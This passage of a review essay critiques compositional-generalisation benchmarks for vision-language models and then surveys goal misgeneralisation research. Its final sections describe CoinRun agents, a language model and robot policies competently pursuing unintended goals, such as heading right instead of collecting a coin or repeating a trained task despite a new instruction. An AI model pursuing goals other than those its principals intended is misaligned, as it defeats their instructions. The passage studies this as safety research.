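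Two of the broader conclusions are less secure. Delisle and Perona write that training with false captions does not help with their edited images, because NegCLIP scored slightly lower than another version of CLIP. But that version divides images into smaller patches and was trained on different data. NegCLIP started from the CLIP model in the table and improved slightly on its score, from 4.4 to 7.0 per cent.

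They also attribute high scores on earlier benchmarks largely to differences between the paired images. SigLIP-2 did score 49.5 per cent on BiVLC, where the images show different scenes. However, Winoground's images also do, and no encoder scored above 15.2 per cent there, so this can't be the whole explanation. CompoSET's images may also be harder to perceive. They contain about 21 detectable objects on average, compared with five in Winoground, and a model that can't make out the edited object will fail regardless of its ability to bind.

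### Frontier models and the order of the options

Delisle and Perona also tested three commercial text-generating models on 200 of the pairs. Such a model doesn't output a similarity score, so they asked it four questions per pair: to choose between the two captions for each image, and between the two images for each caption.

The answers depended heavily on the order of the options. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose an image, it scored 76.5 per cent if the correct image came first and 30 per cent if it came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose the second option instead. An experimenter who always put the correct image first would have greatly overestimated Gemini's ability. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and combined the results:

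| Model | Caption test | Image test | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The 16.7 per cent chance level doesn't apply here, although the two lower group scores are similar to those of the best dual encoders. Guessing independently on four questions would get all four right one time in 16, or about 6 per cent, and less often if an answer counted only when it was right in both orders. Gemini and Haiku therefore did better than such guessing, even though they scored below 16.7 per cent.

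Sonnet's 42.5 per cent on 200 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 49 per cent. Sonnet also wrote the captions, which may have helped it. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these results are more useful as a warning about the order of options than as a measure of frontier models' ability.

### Do the encoders prefer the wrong assignment?

Delisle and Perona interpret the low scores on swapped colours as a sign that encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours to objects. Their reasoning is that a model that merely guessed would score 16.7 per cent, so a model that scores 3 per cent must be doing something worse than guessing. But an encoder can fail for another reason, as these made-up similarities illustrate:

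| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.325 (correct) | 0.320 (wrong) |
| Caption 2 | 0.300 (wrong) | 0.305 (correct) |

The model picks the right image for both captions and the right caption for image 1. For image 2 it picks caption 1, because 0.320 is higher than 0.305, so it fails the group score. Yet the correct pairings have a higher total similarity than the wrong ones, 0.630 against 0.620. The model fails because caption 1 has a higher similarity than caption 2 with both images. A caption might have this advantage because it contains more common words, for example.

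Three quantities separate these effects:

- **Preference for the correct assignment:** D = (a + d) − (b + c)
- **Caption bias:** K = (a + b) − (c + d)
- **Image bias:** M = (a + c) − (b + d)

A bias that raises both similarities for one caption changes K but leaves D the same, and a bias towards one image changes only M. In the example, D is 0.010, K is 0.040 and M is zero.

The caption test requires a > c and d > b. Since a − c = (D + K)/2 and d − b = (D − K)/2, a model passes it exactly when D > |K|. Likewise, it passes the image test when D > |M|. The group score therefore measures how often the preference for the correct assignment exceeds the size of both biases. It can be close to zero even if D is positive for every pair.

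The chance level of one in six assumes random similarities, for which D, K and M are typically about the same size. If an encoder's biases are much larger than its response to the edit, it will score well below 16.7 per cent, whichever assignment it prefers. An encoder that ignored word order, such as a bag-of-words model, would score zero on swaps, because two captions with the same words would get the same embedding and the similarities a and c would be equal. Delisle and Perona write instead that a bag-of-words model would score at chance.

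Several of Delisle and Perona's own results suggest that bias is important. In What's Up, a benchmark of photographs of two objects in different positions, CLIP chose the correct caption 92 per cent of the time when it contained "on" but only 22 per cent when it contained "under". They attribute the low group scores on What's Up to a fixed preference for certain words, but they don't apply this explanation to swapped colours.

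Image bias can be harder to notice. For "left of" and "right of" in What's Up, CLIP picked the correct image about half the time with each phrase, the rate expected from guessing. But it usually picked the same image for both captions, so it got both right in only 3 per cent of pairs. Independent guesses would get both right in 25 per cent. Qwen2-VL, an open generative model that Delisle and Perona scored by the probability of each caption, had a similar problem on CompoSET. It passed the caption test on 36.5 per cent of pairs but the image test on only 0.5 per cent, because some images made both captions more probable.

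The encoders also scored close to zero when the edit swapped nothing and only removed an object or changed its transparency, which confusion between two objects can't easily explain. A score near zero on swapped colours therefore doesn't establish that the encoders prefer the wrong assignment. Frozen CLIP's score on the Concept Binding Benchmark, near the one third expected without binding, also suggests that it is mostly insensitive to the assignment. By the same reasoning, DreamLIP's 18.6 per cent on swapped colours is more impressive than its closeness to 16.7 per cent makes it look, because the model had to overcome any biases to reach that score.

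Counting how often D is positive for each kind of edit would settle the question. In the swapped pairs, D would be positive clearly less than half the time if the encoder favours the wrong assignment, about half the time if it doesn't respond to the assignment, and well over half the time if it binds correctly but has strong biases. The check would take little work or computing time, since Delisle and Perona have released their data and code, and their tests of dual encoders took only six or seven hours on one graphics card.

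*Test-Time Matching* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind, GroupMatch, which counts a model as correct if its best overall matching of captions to images is the right one. For two pairs, this means that D is positive. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a GroupMatch score of 40 per cent would be worse than a group score of 20 per cent, despite being higher. *Test-Time Matching* also describes how to raise the group score by training the model during the test on the matching it has chosen.

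Both GroupMatch and this extra training use the information that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images, which is often unavailable in real uses. A program given only image 2 from the example would still choose the wrong caption for it. GroupMatch is the better measure of whether an encoder's similarities contain information about binding, while the group score is closer to measuring whether someone could rely on those similarities.

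## Comparisons with photographs and with people

Even a suite with no leaks and a fair scoring rule may measure something that matters only in its own drawings. Researchers have three main ways to find out whether results on artificial scenes carry over to photographs:

- **Correlation:** Give many models an artificial test and a photographic one, and check whether both rank the models in the same order. This can show that the artificial test helps people choose between models, but not that the two tests measure the same ability.
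- **Transfer:** Train a model on artificial data and test it on photographs. This can show that artificial data are useful for training, but not that a score on an artificial test predicts anything.
- **Matched scenes:** Test models on the same content in a plain version and a realistic one. This comes closest to isolating the effect of realism.

### Correlation and transfer

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that correlates models' scores on binding or held-out combinations in artificial scenes with their scores on the same ability in photographs. The closest study, *SYNCR* (2026), compared 17 open-weight models on two tasks with real footage and on its own benchmark, which requires reasoning across several computer-generated videos. The benchmark's *Spearman correlation* with the real-footage tasks was 0.86 for one and 0.92 for the other, where 1 means identical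 model rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. After allowing for model size, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.87.

These correlations are high, but *SYNCR* acknowledges that they could come from a general ability to understand video. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *ViCrit* (2025), for example, scores on a single test of visual perception had a correlation of 0.96 with models' average scores on eight vision-language tasks. Any reasonable test that uses images would therefore probably show a high correlation. It would be better evidence if binding in drawings correlated more strongly with binding in photographs than with an unrelated skill, such as reading signs in photographs.

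Studies of transfer leave a similar gap. *SIMIT* (2026) adapted vision-language models using either generated or real examples and measured the gains on 12 benchmarks. Gains from the two kinds of data had a correlation of 0.90 across benchmarks, though real examples usually helped more. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (2025) trained models on captioned photographs together with synthetic pairs. Neither trained on simple scenes like CLEVR's, although *DDRprog* (2018) had suggested transfer from CLEVR as a next step after networks quickly solved that benchmark.

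### The same content with and without a setting

*BYO-Eval* (2025) compared computer-generated chess scenes containing one to eight pieces with photographs of the same scenes rebuilt using a real chess set, ten for each number of pieces. Most models' counts agreed closely across the two versions. This is good evidence that rendering alone need not change a result, but counting a few chess pieces doesn't require binding.

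Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, studied binding itself. Their program chooses two or three everyday objects and gives them colours or positions, such as a red monitor and a blue bicycle. It then makes two versions:

1. The plain caption lists the objects and adds "on a white background".
2. A language model, Gemma 3, writes the contextual caption, which puts the same objects in a realistic setting.
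3. An image generator draws a picture for each caption.
4. Other software counts the objects, and Gemma answers questions about their colours or positions. The program discards any image that fails.

The contextual images are realistic but not photographs, and their labels depend on checks by a model. People agreed with these checks at least 94 per cent of the time. Only about 3 per cent of the three-object colour scenes passed the checks, and these scenes may be unusually easy to interpret, since a model had already interpreted them correctly.

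The benchmark has two kinds of foil. *Swap* foils exchange colours or objects, as in "a blue monitor and a red bicycle". *Confusion* foils can also repeat them, as in "a red monitor and a red bicycle". The table gives accuracy (%) on two-object scenes that exist in both versions, for three of the 20 dual encoders Sbrolli and colleagues tested. The first number is for the plain version and the second for the contextual one.

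| Model | Colour, Swap | Colour, Confusion | Position, Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 6 | 50 |
| CLIP, small | 55 → 55 | 34 → 25 | 54 → 61 |
| CLIP, large | 68 → 69 | 47 → 44 | 61 → 70 |
| SigLIP-2, largest | 72 → 69 | 52 → 42 | 61 → 75 |

Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that context helps with spatial relations but hurts colour binding. Their data clearly support the first claim, since all 20 encoders improved on swapped positions, by 5 to 17 points. The evidence for the second is weaker. On two-object colour swaps, which test binding most directly, scores changed by about three points at most, and several rose. Scores on the Confusion captions did fall for all 20 encoders, by 2 to 11 points.

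The plain background may have given the encoders a shortcut. If red and blue are the only colours in the image, a model can reject "a red monitor and a red bicycle" because the caption leaves out blue. A furnished room contains many colours that the caption doesn't mention, so the missing blue matters less. Context also made objects harder to recognise. Accuracy at naming a single object, which needs no binding, fell by 12 to 26 points.

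The image and the caption change together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Pairing the realistic images with the plain captions, minus the words "on a white background", would help separate the two effects.

Sbrolli and colleagues also argue that low Confusion scores reveal a deeper flaw than failures on swaps. But a two-object colour question has 15 Confusion foils and only one Swap foil, so lower Confusion scores should be expected. By their formula, one of the 15 is "a blue bicycle and a red monitor", which is the true caption in a different order. A model that matched every colour to the right object but ignored the order of the objects would then score 50 per cent. People scored 97.5 per cent on the plain version, so the test they took probably left this caption out.

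The results suggest that scores from suites with bare backgrounds may underestimate how well a model handles spatial relations and overestimate how well it rejects wrong colours. No single correction would therefore make these scores predict performance on realistic scenes.

Rankings can change as well. Across the 20 encoders, the two-object Confusion scores for colour have a Spearman correlation of about 0.66 between the plain and contextual versions. The seven weakest encoders rank in the same order in both. Among the other 13, whose scores are close together, the correlation is about −0.25. The large CLIP model in the table, for example, rises from 12th place to the top two. The plain version separates weak encoders from strong ones but doesn't predict which strong encoder will do best in context.

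Three generative models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored much higher, at about 90 per cent on two-object colour swaps in both versions. Sbrolli and colleagues did not test any of 2026's frontier models. Delisle and Perona's scenes look more like photographs than CLEVR's, but they have no plain versions for comparison.

### Held-out pairs in photographs

Researchers can also hold out combinations from a collection of photographs. In *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) chose 24 pairs of concepts to hold out, such as "white horse", "small plane" and "man eating". They removed a photograph from training if any of its five human-written captions contained a held-out pair. They had captioning networks write five captions for each test photograph and counted a success if any caption contained the pair.

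The two networks succeeded on 3.0 and 6.5 per cent of the photographs. The better one scored 33.3 per cent when its training included the pairs, so its 6.5 per cent should be compared with that figure rather than with 100. People don't mention everything they see. When at least one of the five people who captioned a photograph mentioned the pair, on average only 1.57 of them did.

The networks usually named the object correctly but left out the adjective or used a different one. One network described a small plane as "a white and green airplane". This resembles the ShapeWorld result in which networks rejected true captions about unfamiliar pairs. In both cases the networks favoured wording that had been common in training.

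A network that ranked existing captions, instead of writing new ones, scored 46.3 per cent on held-out concept pairs and 47.0 per cent when those pairs were in its training data. Nikolaus and colleagues take this as a sign of much better compositional generalisation. But every wrong caption in the ranking test mentioned only one of the two concepts. For a white horse, the network could pick a caption containing both "white" and "horse" without checking that the horse was the white thing. The result is good evidence that a network can combine familiar concepts in a new pair, but not that it can bind a property to the right object.

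The hold-out is also less strict than in a generated world. A photograph of a white horse stayed in training if nobody had described the horse as white, and the networks' image features came from models trained on other photographs. The captioning networks failed even though both of these should have made the test easier, but the result covers only networks from 2019.

### Questions that people wrote

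CLEVR-Humans pairs CLEVR's artificial images with questions written by people. According to *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), crowdworkers wrote questions that they thought a smart robot would find hard. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers removed any that most of these workers got wrong. *MDETR* (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) compares several models trained on CLEVR's own questions. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on the human-written questions.

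| Model | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, before fine-tuning | CLEVR-Humans, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 59.9 | 81.7 |

All three models lost about 40 points although the images looked the same. People used words that CLEVR's questions never use, such as "box", and meant something different by "left" and "right". Some questions also needed new operations, such as finding the one object with a unique shape. These differences explain much of the loss, and they have nothing to do with recombining known parts. A near-perfect CLEVR score was therefore a poor predictor of how these models would handle ordinary questions about the same scenes.

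These models are old, and a model trained on far more text should handle the vocabulary better. The comparison is still a useful warning to designers, because realistic pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

### People as the yardstick

ShapeWorld's designers expected people to score almost perfectly on its captions but didn't test this. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues measured human accuracy by giving each of 5,500 test questions to three crowdworkers and taking the majority answer. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017) gives the resulting accuracy as 92.6 per cent, ranging from 86.5 to 96.6 per cent across question types.

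MDETR's score of 99.7 per cent on CLEVR is higher than the human score, but this doesn't show that it reasons better than people. Crowdworkers sometimes miscount, and some of CLEVR's definitions, such as the one for "behind", differ from ordinary usage. A model can learn those definitions from hundreds of thousands of examples. The human score is more useful as a check on the test, since a question that careful people often get wrong may have a doubtful label. In *Auto-Comp*, four evaluators scored between 93.5 and 97.5 per cent, and their errors mostly involved similar colours, such as gold and yellow, or unclear depth.

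None of this measures how well people generalise, because adults already know what a red cube is. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) reduces the help people get from English by using an invented language in which instructions stand for sequences of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" gives three red circles. Participants saw "zup" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, and then had to follow instructions such as "zup fep".

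With only 14 examples in total, people correctly followed 84.3 per cent of new instructions that used a single function and 76.0 per cent of those that combined functions. Recurrent networks trained on the same examples got at most 2.5 per cent right. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Lake and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks or did not pass the study phase. With everyone included, accuracy was 72.0 per cent. By contrast, the SQOOP averages included training runs in which a network failed to generalise.

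People's mistakes followed a pattern. About a quarter of their errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were a colour. In a second experiment, participants learned that "dax" meant red and had to guess what "zup" meant, with only red and blue available. Of 22 people, 18 answered with a single blue circle, evidently assuming that different words have different meanings. Like the learner who assumes that prices add up, people generalise using assumptions that the training data don't supply.

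A network can acquire such assumptions from other tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a Transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules. They then gave it the test with coloured circles, which it answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for people. The human results apparently come from the same experiment as in 2019. On outputs longer than any in the examples, the network scored 77.8 per cent and people scored 72.5 per cent.

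The network also made some human-like errors, but its training had included such errors at roughly the human rate, so the resemblance is not independent evidence. Its accuracy is more informative, because it shows that an ordinary architecture can generalise from a few examples after enough practice at that kind of task. The failures of networks trained on a single artificial world therefore look less like a fixed limit. The practice also makes the comparison with people fairer, since they come to the test with years of it.

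### Whether failure tells more than success

The case against toy scenes is that they leave out much of what makes real scenes hard. Every object has one uniform colour, a definite shape and a clear outline, and the program that generates the scene fixes what each word means. In a photograph, "small" depends on what kind of thing the object is and how far away it is. The captioning networks of Nikolaus and colleagues almost never produced held-out pairs that involved size. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested models on detecting how one object differs from the rest, and found that they often scored 30 to 40 points higher on simple synthetic images than on natural ones. A model with a perfect score on a toy suite could therefore still be unreliable on real scenes.

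Defenders of simple suites can accept all this and still argue that failure is informative. If a model can't bind colours to shapes when there are only two objects on a plain background, it seems unlikely to do so in a crowded photograph. Pearson and colleagues similarly defend their simple images as a diagnostic for weaknesses that complex scenes might hide. Kuhnle and Copestake mean the same thing when they call artificial data necessary but not sufficient.

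Artificial scenes may not be easier in every respect for pretrained models, contrary to what the reply assumes. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested models' cultural knowledge with generated images and with real ones that people had selected. Accuracy was over 21 points lower with images from an older generator, while images from a newer one gave results close to those for real images. The older generator may have drawn the objects badly, but either way the models failed because of the pictures, not because they lacked the knowledge. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) likewise found that models agreed less with human annotators on photorealistic renders than on photographs.

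*Auto-Comp* provides the most direct counterexample. In its tests with swapped positions, the largest SigLIP-2 model chose the right caption 61 per cent of the time on a white background and 75 per cent of the time in a realistic setting. Testing only on white backgrounds would have underestimated the model's ability.

A made-up calculation shows what each side needs to assume. Suppose half of all models can bind in real scenes. The last two columns give the chance that a model has this ability after it fails or passes a toy test.

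| Toy test | Able models that fail | Unable models that fail | Able, given a failure | Able, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Much easier than real scenes | 5% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Unfamiliar style | 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |

In the second row, failure is much stronger evidence than success, because many models that can't handle real scenes still pass. In the third row, success is the stronger evidence. Failure is informative only if models that can handle real scenes rarely fail, and an unfamiliar style of image can make them fail often.

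An experimenter can check for this with a control task that uses the same style of image but doesn't need the ability being tested. The easy searches by Campbell and colleagues and the spheres in CoGenT are both such controls. The plain scenes in *Auto-Comp* have a control for naming objects and colours but none for judging positions, where the plain background did the most harm.

Networks trained from scratch on artificial images don't have this problem, since the drawings are the only style in their training data, but we can infer little about pretrained models from their failures.

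## Experiments on what agents learn to pursue in generated worlds

A system can fail on a new combination because it can't interpret the combination or act on it, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a robot is trained to fetch red boxes, and the red box is always the largest one in the room. An experimenter then offers it a small red box and a large blue one. If the robot drops both boxes, it lacks a capability, but if it smoothly delivers the blue box, it has the capability and has learned to fetch the largest box.

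Caption agreement tests only capability, because the network just outputs "true" or "false", and a wrong answer doesn't reveal what it had learned to aim for. An agent that moves through a world provides more evidence of what it is pursuing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such agents to demonstrate *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

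### A coin that always lay at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A program generates each level. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid deadly obstacles, and receives a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

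The success rate alone would have hidden much of this failure, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 56 per cent for a baseline agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a better control by making the coin invisible. Their agent's reward hardly changed, so it must have been collecting most coins by accident.

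More varied coin positions in training reduced the failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. This generalisation is more impressive because coins never appeared in the first four-fifths of a level during training.

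Other tasks may need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in or near the top right corner, and varied the size of the region where it could appear. The agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

### Working out what the agent was pursuing

The CoinRun agent might have learned to go to the end of the level, to move right, or to reach the wall next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports the explanation that it learned to move right.

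The agent also has a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its movements had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

Moving right may not count as a goal at all, since a simple habit could produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test, which compares the probability that a goal-directed agent would produce a given path with the probability that a simple mechanism without a goal would. They checked the test on paths they had constructed in a grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that imitated a lost agent. They did not apply it to the trained CoinRun agents, and they acknowledge that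 the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. By this definition the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, but saying so adds little to a description of its behaviour.

### The parallel with a held-out combination

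CoinRun has the same structure as a test on held-out combinations. Two features always occur together in training, so the training data can't determine which one the agent should follow, and the test separates them.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It had learned to follow colour, making this experiment the closest parallel to the work of Mascharka and colleagues, whose network trained on CoGenT had used colour to identify shape.

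The difference lies in what a wrong answer reveals. This made-up table gives the results of two agents in levels where the coin has moved:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 50% | 50% |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0% | 50% |
| Dies or gets stuck | 50% | 0% |

Agents A and B both score 50 per cent. Agent A heads for the coin but is bad at avoiding obstacles, while agent B avoids obstacles well but ignores the coin. More practice at avoiding obstacles would help agent A but not agent B. The experimenter can discover this difference only by recording where each agent goes.

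Improving an agent's capability can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate model of what is rewarding. If the model of reward is wrong, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. So a higher score for compositional generalisation would not by itself mean that a system is safer.

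An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained alongside an expert that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner, even though it could observe its negative rewards, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

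### Which feature an agent follows

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated whether researchers can predict an agent's choices from its training. They rewarded agents for reaching one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them in a second stage with a different object. This produced 108 agents, each with a different training history.

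The test used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape. Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes containing two of the objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. They summarised an agent's choices by giving each object a score:

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never required them to choose between two rewarded ones.

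Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem. The two experiments used different shapes, colours and networks, so neither supports a general rule about which feature agents will follow.

Features of the first goal also remained attractive after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the second goal's new feature gained less. An agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring may therefore learn little about rings. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history in this analysis, so chance may explain some individual results, but it is less likely to explain patterns across many agents.

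### A language model that asked for the value of 6

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without a game or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each example, the computer asked the user for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer.

Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, which has none, it tended to respond with a needless question such as "What's 6?" When the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8, so it could still do the arithmetic but tended not to do it without asking a question first. In the examples, a question had always come before the answer, so only a problem without unknowns could test whether Gopher would answer directly.

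The prompt also told Gopher to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables, so it apparently followed the examples over an explicit instruction. Gopher is an old model, and "ask at least one question" may be better described as a copied format than as a goal. The case is still useful because the correct behaviour is unambiguous and Gopher's answer to the follow-up shows that it could do the sum.

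### Robots that carry out the old task

Recent experiments with vision-language-action models make the same separation using spoken-style instructions and simulated robot arms. The LIBERO tasks suit these experiments because, as *APT* notes, the standard test uses the same tasks and objects as training. An experimenter can therefore keep a familiar scene and give a different instruction.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object from the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. In one case, a robot told to put the butter in a basket put the alphabet soup there instead, as it had in training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with over 90 per cent success on the standard tasks scored 0.0 per cent on altered ones.

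In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and measured how often a robot completed the instructed task and how often it completed the scene's original one. The table also gives success rates on the standard tasks, with and without the instruction. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Standard tasks | Standard tasks, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
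|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The test without an instruction resembles a text-only baseline, except that it removes the language instead of the image. OpenVLA-OFT could do most of the standard tasks this way, so those tasks are a poor test of whether it follows instructions. π0 mostly failed without an instruction, yet it often did the old task when given an instruction for a new one. A blank instruction is unfamiliar to a model, so failing when given one is weak evidence that the model uses the meaning of its instructions.

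*LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a separate model that never receives instructions. That model succeeded on 44.6 per cent of a set of household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received instructions.

A robot that completes the old task has a working arm but may still be unable to do the new task. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the old task's object from the scene in 15 of their tasks. π0.5's success rate on the new task rose from 24 to 54 per cent, so it probably had the necessary skill in many of its earlier failures. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 1 to 14 per cent, which suggests that it often also lacked the skill.

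### When the model locates the object but the arm goes elsewhere

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished two shortcuts that could send an arm to the wrong place. Suppose a robot always fetched soup from the left of the table in one scene and butter from the right in another. An experimenter now uses the soup scene, where the butter is in the middle, and asks for butter. The robot may go to one of three places:

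- **Left:** it repeats the task that belongs to the scene.
- **Right:** it goes where butter was in training.
- **Middle:** it finds the butter.

In tests of this kind, three of six models repeated the task associated with the scene. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, usually went to where the requested object used to be. Their movements depended on the instruction, but it served mainly as a cue for a remembered location.

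Zhang and colleagues then looked inside π0.5. When they moved an object, the model's *attention* from the object's name to the image followed it to the new position, although the arm usually returned to the old one. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses information, so they also blocked parts of the network. The instruction can influence the arm's movements directly, or indirectly through the model's representation of the image. Over 200 trials with moved objects, the results were as follows:

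| Change to π0.5 | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The image route evidently helped the arm to find the object, while the direct route pulled it towards the object's old place. With objects in their usual places, the arm still succeeded in 199 of 200 reaches when the direct route was blocked. An in-distribution test would therefore not have shown that the two routes could conflict.

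Strengthening the image route while suppressing the direct one raised π0.5's success on a related set of tasks from 17 to 41 per cent without further training. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small adjustment makes it do the task well. By that standard, π0.5 had some capability that its original behaviour did not show. In π0, neither block produced any reaches to moved objects, and its attention did not follow them. π0 may have lost the ability to locate the object, in which case the two models make the same visible mistake for different reasons, but another intervention might still reveal that ability.

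### Measuring capability and pursuit separately

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separated a model's capability from how it uses that capability. They gave language models a simulated set of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using height measurements that contained random errors. Measuring each block repeatedly would give a better estimate of its height.

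A model might build a short tower because it can't estimate heights, or because it doesn't bother to measure enough. Everitt and colleagues therefore tested height estimation by itself and calculated how tall the towers would be if the model used that ability fully. They defined goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model builds towers averaging 15.9 cm, where random choices would average 15 cm and full use of the model's ability would average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choices divided by its possible gain, or 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

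Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully use their abilities and often took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, but newer models have since replaced all eight. The measure shows how fully a model pursues a given goal, but unlike Fang and colleagues' count of old tasks, it doesn't identify any other goal the model pursues instead.

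### What a known goal adds and leaves out

In a generated world, the intended goal is part of the program. This lets researchers rule out *goal misspecification*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model an imperfect substitute for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the failure can't come from a faulty reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can occur together, and outside a controlled world it may be hard to tell them apart.

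However, correct feedback does not determine what a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict the truth or what the engineer would say, because the two never differ in training. Similarly, a system trained on ShapeWorld's computed labels may learn to predict what is true of a scene or what the program computes, and these would differ only if the program mislabelled a scene.

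Even a perfectly specified reward may leave the intended behaviour undefined in new cases. A reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't settle whether an agent should prefer a yellow gem or a red line. Langosco and colleagues count choosing the gem as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. Real instructions leave out far more. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends and keeps doing so during a pandemic, when she would prefer video calls. Experimenters can test the effect of such a change only if they think of it, and many conditions stay the same throughout training without anyone listing them.

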